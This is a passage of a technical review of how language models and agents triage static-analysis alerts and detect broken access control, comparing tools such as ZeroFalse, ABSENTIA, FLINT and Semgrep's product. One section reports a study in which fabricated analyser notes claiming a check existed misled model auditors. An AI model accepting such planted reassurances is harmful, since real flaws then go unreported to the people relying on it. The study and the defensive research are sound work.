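1. CodeQL scans the project and records the path from source to sink for each alert.
2. ZeroFalse finds the functions on that path and extracts the code between the recorded steps, including the calls that carry data from one function to another.
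3. It adds notes on where untrusted data enters, how it moves and which steps might make it safe.
4. It adds a rubric of 10 to 20 short rules for the type of weakness. For trust boundary violations, the rubric directs the model to authentication and authorisation checks.
5. The model returns a verdict and a confidence level in a fixed format.

The model therefore receives only the part of the program that ZeroFalse selects. ZeroFalse may leave out a permission check if it is in a configuration file or in a function that is not on the data's path.

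Iranmanesh and colleagues tested ten models on CodeQL alerts from the OWASP Java benchmark and from seven real projects. Their results section scores the models as filters, so "recall" there means the share of false alarms removed, and "precision" means the share of dismissals that were right. The real projects supplied 58 alerts, of which 35 were false and 23 real. Converted into counts, four of the results are:

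| Model | False alarms removed, out of 35 | Real flaws dismissed, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 |

Iranmanesh and colleagues rank models by F1, which puts gpt-oss-20b third of these four and far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But gpt-oss-20b hid more than a fifth of the real flaws and Gemini hid none, so a team that wants to avoid missing flaws would rank Gemini higher.

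The sample is too small to show that GPT-5 is safe. A model that wrongly dismisses 12% of real flaws would still have about a one in twenty chance of dismissing none out of 23. Two projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and no real flaws, so those false alarms are not 35 independent tests. The labels come from comparing each alert with the published fix for one known flaw, so an alert about a different, undisclosed flaw could be mislabelled.

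The added context helped most models on the real projects. GPT-5's F1 score rose from 0.62 with only the alert message and a few nearby lines to 0.96 with the full prompt, but Gemini's fell from 0.62 to 0.37. The full prompt added the path, the rubric and a checklist all at once, so it is unclear from this experiment which of them mattered.

An agent can look for missing context itself. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested SWE-agent, which can search a repository, with Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 CodeQL alerts from C and C++ projects. The code was newer than the model's training data. The agent removed 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed 1 of 28 real problems. When Xiong and Zhang stopped it from opening other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. When they put the same files into a single prompt instead, the model removed only 8 of the 22 false alarms. The agent evidently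 gained from choosing what to read next based on what it had found. However, many of the alerts concerned numeric types or unused variables, so the results are only weak evidence of how well an agent can judge who is trusted.

### Outsiders' code in a privileged workflow

GitHub Actions is an example where the verdict on an alert depends on who is trusted. It runs a project's automated scripts, called workflows, when something happens in the project's repository. Many projects use workflows to test proposed changes. On a public project, a stranger can copy the repository, edit the copy and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept the changes.

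The event that starts a workflow determines its privileges. The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* contrasts two such events:

| Event | Privileges when the change comes from a stranger's copy |
|---|---|
| `pull_request` | No access to the project's secrets, and a token that can only read |
| `pull_request_target` | Privileged |

A secret might be the password for publishing a new release. If a privileged workflow fetches the stranger's code and builds it, that code can run with the project's privileges. In the notation used for Kylin, C includes anyone who can open a pull request, while E includes only the maintainers. Running the same build commands in an unprivileged workflow is an ordinary test run.

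Privilege separation solves the problem. GitHub recommends handling the contribution in an unprivileged workflow, then performing privileged operations in a second workflow. For example, the first could run the tests and the second could post the result. The separation only works if the second workflow treats the first one's output as untrusted data and never executes it.

CodeQL has rules for privileged workflows that fetch untrusted code or insert untrusted text into commands. Many of the resulting alerts are false because the project first checks that a maintainer started the workflow. According to GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's security research team, these checks take too many forms for a static analyser to match easily, but a human reviewer usually spots them at once. The team therefore had a model, mostly Claude Sonnet 3.5, work through a series of small tasks for each alert:

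| Question | Answer that clears the alert |
|---|---|
| Which events start the workflow? | Only events that give it no privileges |
| Is the workflow switched off? | Yes |
| Which permissions and secrets does it use? | Restricted permissions and no secrets |
| Can the outsider's contribution do harm? | The inserted text is sanitised or limited, or nothing runs the fetched code |
| If other workflows call this one, who can start them? | No privileged workflow reaches it |

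For each task, the model starts afresh, cites the lines of code that support its answer and saves notes for later tasks. It then writes a report on any alert not ruled out, and a person reviews it. The team found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way, using CodeQL alerts from GitHub Actions and JavaScript projects. The model could only fetch and search files, so it never ran code.

Thirty real flaws are a useful result from an old model, but the team doesn't state how many alerts the model examined or how many real flaws it rejected. It probably rejected some, because the system dismisses a report with missing or inconsistent information as a likely hallucination. This suits researchers looking for some of the flaws in many projects, because it saves them time for better leads. It would be a poor default for a maintainer responsible for every flaw in one project.

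At first the model read the list of events from the workflow file, but it sometimes left events out or produced contradictory answers about whether they gave the workflow privileges. The team replaced those steps with ordinary code, which made the answers much more consistent, and kept the model for tasks such as finding permission checks.

A platform can also make the context easier for simple tools to detect. In June, GitHub (2026) announced a protection for the standard step that fetches code. Projects that need to fetch outsiders' code in a privileged workflow must now set an option called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which GitHub named to be easy to spot in code review and static analysis. A text search can find the option, but deciding whether a project has a good reason to use it still requires judgement.

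### When a model dismisses a real flaw

Xiong and Zhang needed about 20 hours to label 48 alerts by hand, or 25 minutes each. A model that judges alerts can save that time, but when it wrongly dismisses a flaw, the team may believe that somebody has checked the code. If p is the probability that an alert is real, L the cost of leaving the flaw in place and c the cost of a review, dismissing the alert without a review pays only when:

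p × L < c

If reviewing an alert takes 25 minutes and missing a real flaw would eventually create 100 hours of work, a model should dismiss one only when the chance that it is real is below about 0.4%.

Dismissing an alert also takes a stronger argument than confirming one. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* points out, one run of the program that triggers the error is enough to confirm a flaw, but dismissing the alert requires ruling out every such run. For example, the claim "only administrators can reach this function" is false if even one overlooked caller skips the permission check.

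Models are far from meeting that standard on questions of trust. Xiong and Zhang's best filter on the OWASP benchmark, again SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, cut the share of safe cases still flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%. It also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws (22%), and the errors were very uneven:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
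| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookie setting | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |

The agent judged alerts well when the code showed untrusted data reaching a dangerous operation, but badly when the verdict depended on a policy or a threat model. In those cases, it tended to treat real flaws as mere departures from best practice or to assume protections that did not exist.

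ZeroFalse did much better on CodeQL's alerts from the same benchmark. Its strongest models had a precision of about 0.98, which implies that each dismissed only around ten of more than 1,400 real flaws. The rubrics may have helped by telling the model what counts as a violation, but the two studies mostly used different models, so comparing them can't confirm this. Even with the rubrics, only GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept high scores on both trust boundaries and cryptography.

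Headline figures can hide the losses. Xiong and Zhang report that agents identified up to 93.3% of false alarms among 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects. The published percentages imply these counts for OpenHands, the agent that achieved it, with three models:

| Model | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
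| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

The configuration with the best headline figure dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. One researcher assigned most of the labels, and the sample is small, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. *Sifting the Noise* therefore recommends using agents to support a reviewer's decisions rather than to suppress alerts automatically.

Newer models still have this problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* tested GPT-5.5 on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. It compared its own system, EVIDENT, in which a conventional analyser gives the verdict, with filters in which the model gives it.

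| Filter, all with GPT-5.5 | False alarms removed, out of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

The cautious instruction helped and had almost no downside, but Codex still dismissed more than a quarter of the bugs. EVIDENT has the lowest overall accuracy of the four, at 71%, because keeping a false alarm and hiding a bug count equally as errors. When the model received EVIDENT's analysis and made the final decision itself, it dismissed four real bugs and removed four fewer false alarms.

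This remedy works only if an analyser can decide the question. An analyser can calculate whether a number stays within the bounds of an array, but not whether a company trusts its project administrators. For alerts like Kylin's, it is therefore safer to have the language model state which threat model its dismissal assumes and have a person accept or reject that assumption.

A reason accepted for dismissing one alert can mislead a model that judges later ones. GitHub Security Lab's system gives the model people's recorded reasons for dismissing earlier alerts, so that it can recognise a project's own permission checks. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that models rely too readily on such reassurance. They asked models to audit C and C++ functions accompanied by analyser notes, some of them fabricated. False notes that a check was present lowered the detection of real flaws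 by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check.

The notes in ZeroFalse could mislead a model in the same way. In an example from Iranmanesh and colleagues, a note marks a URL-decoding step as a potential mitigation, although decoding does not sanitise the data and can undo an earlier check. Liu and Gao had some success using a separate request to compare each note with the code before the audit. When they showed the model which notes had failed this comparison, its accuracy with falsely reassuring notes rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was too little to rule out chance.

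## Finding permission checks that are missing

Tools often raise no alert when a permission check is missing, so a reviewer has nothing to judge. *RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) gives the example of a page on which an administrator can delete a table of users. If the programmer forgets to check that the caller is an administrator, any visitor can delete the table. A taint analyser reports nothing whether or not the check is there, because the command is fixed text that contains no input from the visitor.

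In November 2025, a broken access control flaw in OpenReview, a platform that many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. Duarte and colleagues report that people who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

To find these flaws, a tool needs to know which requests the application should refuse. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, compare two decisions about each request q: the one that the designers intended and the one that the code makes. An application has broken access control if, for at least one request:

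intended(q) = deny and actual(q) = allow

The source code determines the actual access decision, but developers rarely write down the intended one. For the invoice handler, the intended decision depends on permitted(u, r), the relation between users and the invoices they may read. A tool has to reconstruct enough of that relation to detect when the code accepts a user-invoice pair outside it.

### Why one line of code can't settle the question

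An analyser can show an injection flaw as a path through the code. A missing check has no line of its own, because the line that fetches an invoice by number looks the same in a safe application as in an unsafe one. The handler below contains no ownership check, but either of the two checks in other files would make it safe:

```python
# handlers.py
@login_required
def show_invoice(request):
    return load_invoice(request.args["number"])

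# services.py: the loading function may check the owner
def load_invoice(number):
    invoice = db.get(Invoice, number)
    if invoice.owner_id != current_user.id:
        raise Forbidden()
    return invoice

# routes.py: or the list of addresses may wrap the handler in a check
routes = {"/invoice": owner_only(show_invoice)}
```

A reader who starts from the handler can reach `load_invoice` by following the call, but nothing in the handler leads to `routes.py`. Frameworks also let developers put checks in a parent class or in middleware, which is code that runs before the handler.

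Let R(h) be all the code that runs between the arrival of a request for handler h and the moment the data leaves the server or changes. A claim that the check is missing means:

for every piece of code c in R(h), c does not limit the caller to permitted resources

Duarte and colleagues describe saying that a check is missing as a claim about the whole application, because a single overlooked check makes it false. A rule that can't examine all of R(h) has to report either every lookup by identifier, which produces many false alarms, or none.

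### Earlier tools that inferred the policy

Sun, Xu and Su noted in *Static Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (2011) that precise specifications of the intended policy are hard to obtain. Several groups have looked for a substitute in the application itself.

RoleCast assumes that programmers get most checks right, so an omission should stand out from similar code. It works in four steps:

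1. For each place where the program changes the database, RoleCast collects the conditions that decide whether execution gets there. It keeps those in which one branch ends the request early, as a failed permission check usually does.
2. It sorts the code into user roles, such as customers and administrators, by finding groups that share as few program files as possible.
3. Within each role, it identifies the variables that the code consistently checks before changing the database.
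4. It reports code that omits or varies the check. It also reports a role with only one example, because there is nothing to compare it with.

Son and colleagues' RoleCast found 13 new flaws and raised 3 false alarms across 11 applications. It checks only operations that insert, update or delete data, so it would ignore `show_invoice`, which only reads. It also relies on a convention, common in 2011, of giving each web page its own program files.

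MACE, a tool from 2014, also looks for inconsistency, but it compares the ownership checks on different routes to the same kind of data. People first have to mark the variables that identify the user. Near and Jackson's tool, described in *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications using a Catalog of Access Control Patterns* (2016), instead takes its policy from a catalogue of common access control patterns and checks whether each way an application exposes data matches one of them. Developers only have to state which of their data types correspond to those in the catalogue.

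Liu, Shi and colleagues, in *MOCGuard* (2025), read ownership from the structure of the database. For the invoice application, the relevant tables might look like this:

| Table | Columns | How MOCGuard would classify it |
|---|---|---|
| accounts | id, username, password | The user table, because it holds login details |
| invoices | number, account_id, total | User-owned, because account_id refers to the user table |
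| invoice_lines | id, invoice_number, item | User-owned, if the program reads numbers from the invoices table and uses them to look up lines |

To make the last inference, MOCGuard must trace values from one query's results, through the Java code, into another query's conditions. It repeats the search until it finds no more user-owned tables. It then traces requests to operations on those tables and looks for an ownership check. The query itself may require the owner's identifier to match, or the Java code may compare the stored owner with the logged-in user. MOCGuard accepts the check only if the request can't control the identifier on the user's side of the comparison.

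MOCGuard reported 180 flaws in 37 Java applications, and the researchers confirmed 161 by testing running copies. They call the resulting 89% "recall", but it is precision. All 19 false alarms concerned reading data that has an owner but is open to others. In an online shop, for example, only the seller may change a product's price, but every buyer may see it. Shared invoices would cause the same false alarm, because the account_id column shows who owns an invoice but not who else may read it.

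Liu, Shi and colleagues also rebuilt MACE for Java and ran it on the same applications, where it found 47 of the 161 flaws. MACE compares routes, so it can't detect a missing check that the developers never wrote anywhere, which explains most of the flaws it missed. The 161 flaws include everything that either tool found, so the test doesn't measure how many both missed.

### How ABSENTIA reads an application

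ABSENTIA, which Duarte and colleagues published in October 2026, has language-model agents infer the policy from the code. Before any agent looks for flaws, others build a map of the application's routes, the combinations of address and request type to which it responds:

1. A profiling agent reads the directory layout, dependency lists and imports. It identifies the language, framework, database libraries and login system, and works out whether the application separates users by ownership, by ranked roles or by both.
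2. Two extraction agents independently read the routing and handler files. They write search patterns for the expressions that this application uses to declare routes, read requests, check permissions and query the database.
3. ABSENTIA combines the two sets of patterns and applies them mechanically. The resulting map lists the files and lines that belong to each route.

The profile for Indico, an open-source conference management system, includes the Flask framework and the PostgreSQL database. The extraction agents identified `session.user` as the expression for the caller and `request.view_args` as a source of request values. ABSENTIA needs these details because even two Flask applications may declare routes and check permissions differently.

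A separate agent then audits each route. It lists the properties that the route should guarantee, looks for the code that enforces each one, and tries to describe a request that the application would accept although the property forbids it. Duarte and colleagues call this invariant falsification. If the code enforces the property, the agent reports nothing. Otherwise, it has to fill in a fixed set of fields, which for the unprotected invoice handler might contain:

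| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Property | Only the account that owns an invoice can read it |
| Code | The line that fetches the invoice by number alone |
| Request | A logged-in user asks for an invoice belonging to another account |
| Precondition | The user has an ordinary account |
| Effect | The server returns the other customer's invoice |

This format forces the agent to commit to a specific claim that a reviewer can check. The agent never sends the request.

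A final stage looks for flaws that involve two routes. For example, one route might let a user choose an uploaded file's name, which is harmless unless another route serves files from the same place without checking them. During the audit, agents record such behaviour even when it breaks no property. ABSENTIA then pairs records that concern the same source file and gives each pair to another agent. This stage produced 42 combined findings in the main test, and a model confirmed about half of the 13 it checked. None of the disclosed flaws in the test required two routes, so the stage contributed nothing to the recall figures.

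### The test on 30 disclosed flaws

Duarte and colleagues built a benchmark called BAC-BENCH from 30 disclosed flaws in 25 open-source projects. Eighteen of the flaws are in Python code, 9 in TypeScript and 3 in JavaScript. Some of the repairs to these flaws added a missing check, while others corrected a check that tested the wrong thing. Liu, He and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated collection of 46 flaws, which tests how well models repair access control.

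The applications are large, with a median of 151,000 lines of server code and 220 routes. Maintainers disclosed all the flaws in July 2025 or later, and the family of models that ABSENTIA uses has a documented training cutoff of June 2025. The disclosures therefore probably weren't in the training data, though the model's developer gives no cutoff for the exact version.

To decide whether any of a tool's many reports described the disclosed flaw, the researchers first discarded reports that concerned neither the relevant files nor the affected routes. For Semgrep, this left 66 of 6,398 reports. A language model then compared each remaining report with a description of the flaw, without being told which tool had produced the report. A security researcher repeated 85 of these comparisons and agreed with the model on 81.

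| Tool | Flaws found, out of 30 | Found and no longer reported after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |
| Undirected agent | 3 | 3 |
| ABSENTIA | 19 | 17 |

The undirected agent used the same model as ABSENTIA, MiniMax-2.5, but had no map and no procedure for working through the routes. In two cases, ABSENTIA still reported the flaw after it had been fixed.

The analysers' zeros show that the standard rule sets don't find these flaws. They are weaker evidence of a limit on what rules can express, although Duarte and colleagues interpret them as consistent with one. Yang and colleagues point out that CodeQL's only IDOR query is for C#, which BAC-BENCH doesn't include. MOCGuard uses CodeQL for its data flow analysis, so CodeQL can help find missing ownership checks once another step has worked out who owns what. The test provides little evidence about static analysis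 that first infers a policy, because Duarte and colleagues didn't run MOCGuard, which handles only Java, or any of the older tools that work this way.

ABSENTIA missed 11 flaws. For three of them, the extraction agents' patterns didn't match the vulnerable route, so no agent audited it. These three flaws were in applications that use different frameworks, and Duarte and colleagues found no common cause. For the other eight, an agent audited the vulnerable route but didn't report the flaw.

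Repeated runs gave fairly stable results on small applications. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of the eight cases with fewer than 100 routes. It found four of the flaws every time and missed two every time. It found the flaw in Aegra in four of the five runs and the one in Rallly in three.

| How to count a flaw in one of these eight cases | Recall |
|---|---|
| Average of single runs | 68% |
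| Found in at least one of five runs | 75% |
| Found in all five runs | 50% |

Running ABSENTIA again would therefore find few of the flaws it missed. It ran only once on the larger applications because repeat runs would have cost too much, so it is unknown whether those results are equally stable.

### Why direction mattered more than the model

Duarte and colleagues separated the effects of the map and the falsification step by adding them one at a time:

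| Method, all with MiniMax-2.5 | Flaws found, out of 30 | Average reports per case | Reports confirmed by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undirected agent | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent for each route | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent for each route, with falsification | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

Almost all the extra recall came from giving each route its own agent. The undirected agent could take 200 steps but used only 59 on average. In 24 of the 30 runs, it stopped because it judged the audit complete, and in the other six it filled its context window. The applications had a median of 220 routes each, so it probably did not examine most of them. Its few reports were usually correct, so its main weakness was coverage.

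Replacing the model made much less difference. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, ABSENTIA still failed to map the three missing routes. When Sonnet 5 audited the routes that MiniMax-2.5 had mapped, it reported 22 of the 27 flaws it could have found there, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, the cheaper model. Sonnet 5 found four flaws that MiniMax-2.5 had missed but missed one that MiniMax-2.5 had found, and a difference that small could be random variation.

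The experiment did not test Sonnet 5 on a whole application without a map, and a stronger model might explore more thoroughly on its own. It also compared one undirected agent with hundreds of directed ones. Running the undirected agent many times and pooling its reports would have shown how much of the gain came from direction and how much from extra computation.

Other results also support telling the model where to look. When Yang and colleagues pointed two coding agents at the relevant endpoint, the agents distinguished the vulnerable version from the repaired one in 79.6% and 74.3% of pairs, although both ran on an inexpensive model. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) states that a model searching a repository freely can miss up to 90% of its endpoints. Semgrep's product first lists the endpoints with conventional program analysis, then gives them to a model one at a time. The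 company calls this the biggest reason for the product's high recall.

In a related test on IDOR flaws, Semgrep reported 59.9% recall for its own product, 13.9% for Anthropic's Claude Security with a Mythos model, and 11.3% for OpenAI's Codex Security. The exact gap may be unreliable because Semgrep ran the comparison itself. Still, products built on very capable models seem to miss most IDOR flaws when they aren't required to examine every endpoint.

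### Precision and cost

Duarte and colleagues estimated precision by having another model, Claude Opus 4.8, check up to 20 reports from each method in each case. It confirmed 50.8% of ABSENTIA's reports. A security researcher, who is one of the authors, then reviewed 100 of the model's decisions without seeing its answers. Among the 73 reports that both the model and the researcher read as being about authorisation, the results were:

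| Who checked the reports | ABSENTIA | Without falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 50% | 43% |
| Security researcher | 42% | 43% |

The researcher's figures contain no evidence that falsification improves precision, as Duarte and colleagues acknowledge. Its clearest benefit is cutting the number of reports by about a third without a net loss of disclosed flaws.

That reduction may also discard real flaws that nobody has disclosed, and recall on 30 disclosed flaws can't rule this out. Multiplying the number of reports by the model's confirmation rates gives about 39 confirmed reports per case with falsification and 48 without it. Several reports may describe the same flaw, so these figures don't show how many distinct flaws falsification discards.

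ABSENTIA produces 77 reports per case, compared with 213 from Semgrep. A reviewer still has to read them all, and the ratings don't help in deciding where to start because ABSENTIA gives most reports its highest confidence rating. Xiong and Zhang needed 25 minutes per alert in their study of CodeQL's alerts. At that rate, 77 reports would take about 32 hours.

By comparison, running the model cost a median of $44, ranging from $2 to $316, or about $0.20 per route audited. When the code changes, ABSENTIA can reuse its verdict on any route whose underlying files haven't changed. It reused 37% of the verdicts in the median case. It reused at least 70% in nine of the 30 cases, but none in eight, because the change in those eight affected a file that most routes depend on.

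### Where the permission check is located

In Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs* (2025), the company's researchers took a closer look at the IDOR reports from their earlier experiment and added results from a newer model, GPT-5-Codex. They grouped the reports according to where the application checks permission. The table shows how many reports in each group were correct:

| Location of the check | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | Codex, o4-mini | Codex, GPT-5-Codex |
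|---|---|---|---|
| No check anywhere | 11 of 16 | No reports | 0 of 5 |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 25 |
| Spread across several files, or in custom role logic | 0 of 19 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 10 |
| In the framework or middleware | 0 of 18 | No reports | 0 of 4 |

The Claude Code column adds up to 14 correct reports, but another table in the same post gives 13. The post's total of 15 correct reports for all three agents also implies 13. Semgrep doesn't explain the difference.

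One application in the "no check" group had a function named `validate_project_access` whose body contained only a note to implement it later. Claude Code correctly reported the missing check. The five wrong reports in that group may have flagged data that the developers meant to be public, a mistake that Semgrep saw often.

Claude Code's 37 reports in the last two groups were all wrong. In a typical example, a handler fetched a project without any visible check, but the function it called allowed only the project's owner access. In another, the handler's class inherited its login and administrator checks from a parent class. Semgrep found that the agents usually reasoned about a single function or, at best, a single file.

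Semgrep concludes that agents perform best when the relevant logic is in one place. The table supports only part of this conclusion, because its groups partly reflect whether a report was correct. A report of a missing permission check is almost always false if the application does the check in another file, and usually true if there is no check anywhere. The 37 errors show that Claude Code often overlooked distant checks, but not how many real flaws it missed in applications that spread this logic across files. GPT-5-Codex found one real flaw in such an application.

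One of Claude Code's correct reports led to a repair in Indico. The flaw was in a function that returned a user's details. In simplified form, the function was:

```python
def export_user(self, user):
    if not user:
        raise LoginRequired()
    user = User.get(self.requested_id)
    if not user.can_be_modified(user):
        raise Forbidden()
    return details(user)
```

At first, `user` is the person making the request. The fourth line replaces that value with the person whose details the caller wants. The permission check therefore tests whether the requested person may modify their own account, which is always true. Separate variables would have kept the caller distinct from the requested person.

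OSV's *CVE-2025-59034* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw as medium severity (4.3 out of 10) and states that Indico's maintainers fixed it in version 3.3.8. According to Semgrep, standard rules would usually miss this mistake, but a custom rule could detect it. Ineffective checks like this one are common, and only 40 of the 112 new access-control flaws that Yang and colleagues confirmed involved no check.

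### GitHub's scan of more than 40 repositories

GitHub Security Lab extended its system for judging CodeQL alerts so that it could search for flaws without starting from an analyser's findings. The lab used a GPT-5 model on more than 40 repositories, mostly multi-user web applications.

The system first has the model divide a repository into components and record each one's purpose, its entry points and what an ordinary user can do with it. The model uses these notes to suggest types of flaw that each component might contain. It then investigates each suggestion in a separate task with a fresh context, where it is told that the suggestions are unverified and that finding no flaw is acceptable. In its 2025 prompt, Semgrep instead told the agent that several flaws had already been reported.

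A flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it lets an attacker gain a privilege that the component isn't meant to give. In one case, the model found inconsistent rules for copying documents but dismissed the issue, because any user who could read a document could already copy its text by hand.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,003 |
| Suggestions that the model judged to be vulnerabilities | 139 |
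| Remaining after the team removed duplicates | 91 |
| False alarms | 20 |
| Real but of low severity | 52 |
| Serious enough to report | 19 |

Of the 91 findings, 71 were real, which is a precision of 78%. For a maintainer interested only in serious flaws, precision was 21%. The team later added a filter for low-severity findings, which removed about half of them but also rejected a couple of borderline flaws that the team had reported.

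Two of the flaws the team has reported since it began using the system were in software for online shops. WooCommerce let logged-in customers see the orders of people who had bought without an account, including their names, addresses and phone numbers. Spree exposed guests' addresses and phone numbers even to visitors who hadn't logged in. The developers of both have released fixes or security notices. The team has reported more than 80 flaws in all, including some from later scans.

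GitHub also breaks down the suggestions by type. The main categories are:

| Type of flaw | Suggestions | Judged to be vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDOR and other access control | 241 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 131 | 17 | 13.0% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 110 | 17 | 15.5% |
| Authentication | 91 | 15 | 16.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | 75 | 13 | 17.3% |
| Path traversal | 61 | 10 | 16.4% |
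| Server-side request forgery | 45 | 7 | 15.6% |
| Command injection | 39 | 5 | 12.8% |
| Business logic | 24 | 6 | 25.0% |
| SQL injection | 9 | 0 | 0% |

GitHub concludes that language models are particularly good at finding logic flaws, citing the 25% for business logic and the large number of access-control findings. The table is weak evidence for this. The business logic figure is based on six findings, and the share for access control is close to the shares for path traversal and request forgery. Access control has the most findings mainly because the model made the most suggestions about it, in applications that GitHub had chosen partly for their complicated permissions.

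The percentages also measure only how often the model accepted its own suggestions. They date from before the team removed duplicates and checked the findings, and GitHub doesn't break down the 20 false alarms or the 19 serious flaws by type. The scan therefore shows that a model can find valuable access-control flaws in working software, but it doesn't show that the model judges these flaws more accurately than it judges injection flaws.

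GitHub's researchers had to check only about two findings per repository, far fewer than ABSENTIA produces. But GitHub gives no recall figure, so nobody knows how many flaws its more selective search missed. The researchers found no invented evidence in the false alarms. Some false alarms arose because the model overlooked one of an application's several layers of authentication, the same kind of mistake Claude Code made in Semgrep's study.

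## Permission checks that trust the wrong data

Many applications with broken access control do check permissions, but the check relies on data that can't show whether the caller is authorised. For example, the invoice handler trusted an "owner" field in the request, and the Indico function confused the caller with the requested person. A reviewer therefore has to determine which copy of each fact is authoritative.

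Suppose a logged-in user asks to delete an invoice. The decision involves four facts:

| Fact | Copy the program can rely on | Copy it can't rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The account in the login session | A user number in the request |
| Who owns the invoice | The owner stored with the invoice | An "owner" field in the request |
| What the user may do | The roles stored on the server | A role named in the request |
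| Which invoice to delete | The number in the request | None |

The invoice number has to come from the request because only the caller knows which invoice they want. The server can use that number to find the record, but not to establish who owns it. MITRE warns that callers can also change values in hidden form fields and unencrypted cookies, and recommends checking the user's privileges for the requested record at every data access.

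### Four conditions for a sound check

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published FLINT, a tool built around an exact definition of a sound check. It examines endpoints, the functions that answer requests from outside. Before an endpoint's operation on a record takes effect, a check must meet four conditions. Each line of code below breaks one of them in a handler that is about to delete `invoice`:

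| The check must | A line that fails |
|---|---|
| Act for the authenticated caller | `if invoice.owner_id != request.args["user"]: raise Forbidden()` |
| Concern the record that the operation affects | `if project.owner_id != current_user.id: raise Forbidden()` |
| End the request when it fails | `if invoice.owner_id != current_user.id: log("denied")` |
| Be strong enough for the operation | `if not current_user.may_read(invoice): raise Forbidden()` |

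FLINT expresses strength as a level of authority: none (0), read (1), write (2) or full (3). Reading a record needs level 1, and writing, deleting or creating one needs level 2. Let auth(p, o) be the authority over record o that checks have established by the time execution along path p reaches the operation. The endpoint is safe if, for every path p:

auth(p, o) ≥ need(operation)

A handler may load an invoice, check its stored owner and then return it, because a read exposes data only when the data leaves the endpoint. A deletion, however, takes effect as soon as its statement runs.

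The requirement that the check concern the right record is an old one. OWASP's *Top 10 2013 A4* (2013) told reviewers to verify that the user may access the exact resource requested. It is easy to break when one record belongs to another, as in this handler for deleting a line from an invoice:

```python
def delete_line(request):
    invoice = db.get(Invoice, request.args["invoice"])
    if invoice.owner_id != current_user.id:
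        raise Forbidden()
    db.run("DELETE FROM invoice_lines WHERE id = ?",
           [request.args["line"]])
```

The check uses the real caller and the stored owner, and it stops the request if the caller fails the check. But it covers only the invoice. The last statement deletes an invoice line, and nothing verifies that the line belongs to that invoice. Adding `AND invoice_number = ?` to the query, with the number of the checked invoice, would restrict it to that invoice's lines.

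In four repositories, Semgrep's product reported 63 IDOR flaws that Anthropic's Claude Security missed. Semgrep found this pattern repeatedly among them, along with two others. Some queries selected records by an identifier from the request without limiting the results to the caller's own records. Some workflow actions, such as starting a process, checked that the process was ready to start but not that the caller was in charge of it.

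### A check built from the caller's own identity

Yang and colleagues' main example comes from a business-intelligence platform that they don't name. One of its endpoints revokes a personal access token, a credential that scripts use to call the platform. Translated into Python and simplified, the code is:

```python
def revoke_token(request):
    delete_token(request.caller, request.path["token_id"])

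def delete_token(caller, token_id):
    description = {
        "organisation": caller.organisation_id,
        "owner": caller.id,
        "token": token_id,
    }
    if abilities(caller).cannot("delete", Token(description)):
        raise Forbidden()
    db.run("DELETE FROM tokens WHERE id = ?", [token_id])
```

The platform uses a permission library called CASL. In an example from CASL's documentation, a rule lets a user read posts whose author number is 1, and the program passes in a post for the library to compare with the rule. The programmer has to label the post with its type because objects from the database don't include it. The library checks whatever record it receives and cannot verify that the record matches the one in the database.

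Here the program never reads the stored token. It writes a description in which the token belongs to the caller, then asks whether the caller may delete a token like that. A sensible policy requires:

stored_owner(token_id) = caller

The code instead tests whether the caller is the caller. The check approves everyone, whoever owns the token.

A rule that looks for a permission check would accept this one, because the call uses the right library, names the right action and type of record, comes before the deletion and ends the request if it fails. A taint rule would find no injection, because the query is parameterised. Someone who knew about this mistake could write a rule for it, but the rule would have to check where each field of the description came from.

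The language model in FLINT, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also did not flag the check. When Yang and colleagues gave it the endpoint's code and asked for authorisation flaws, it reported none. It cited the call to the permission library when they asked whether anything restricted the deletion.

Tracing each value back to its origin exposes the error:

| Value given to the check | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
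| organisation | The caller's account |
| owner | The caller's account |
| token | The client's request |

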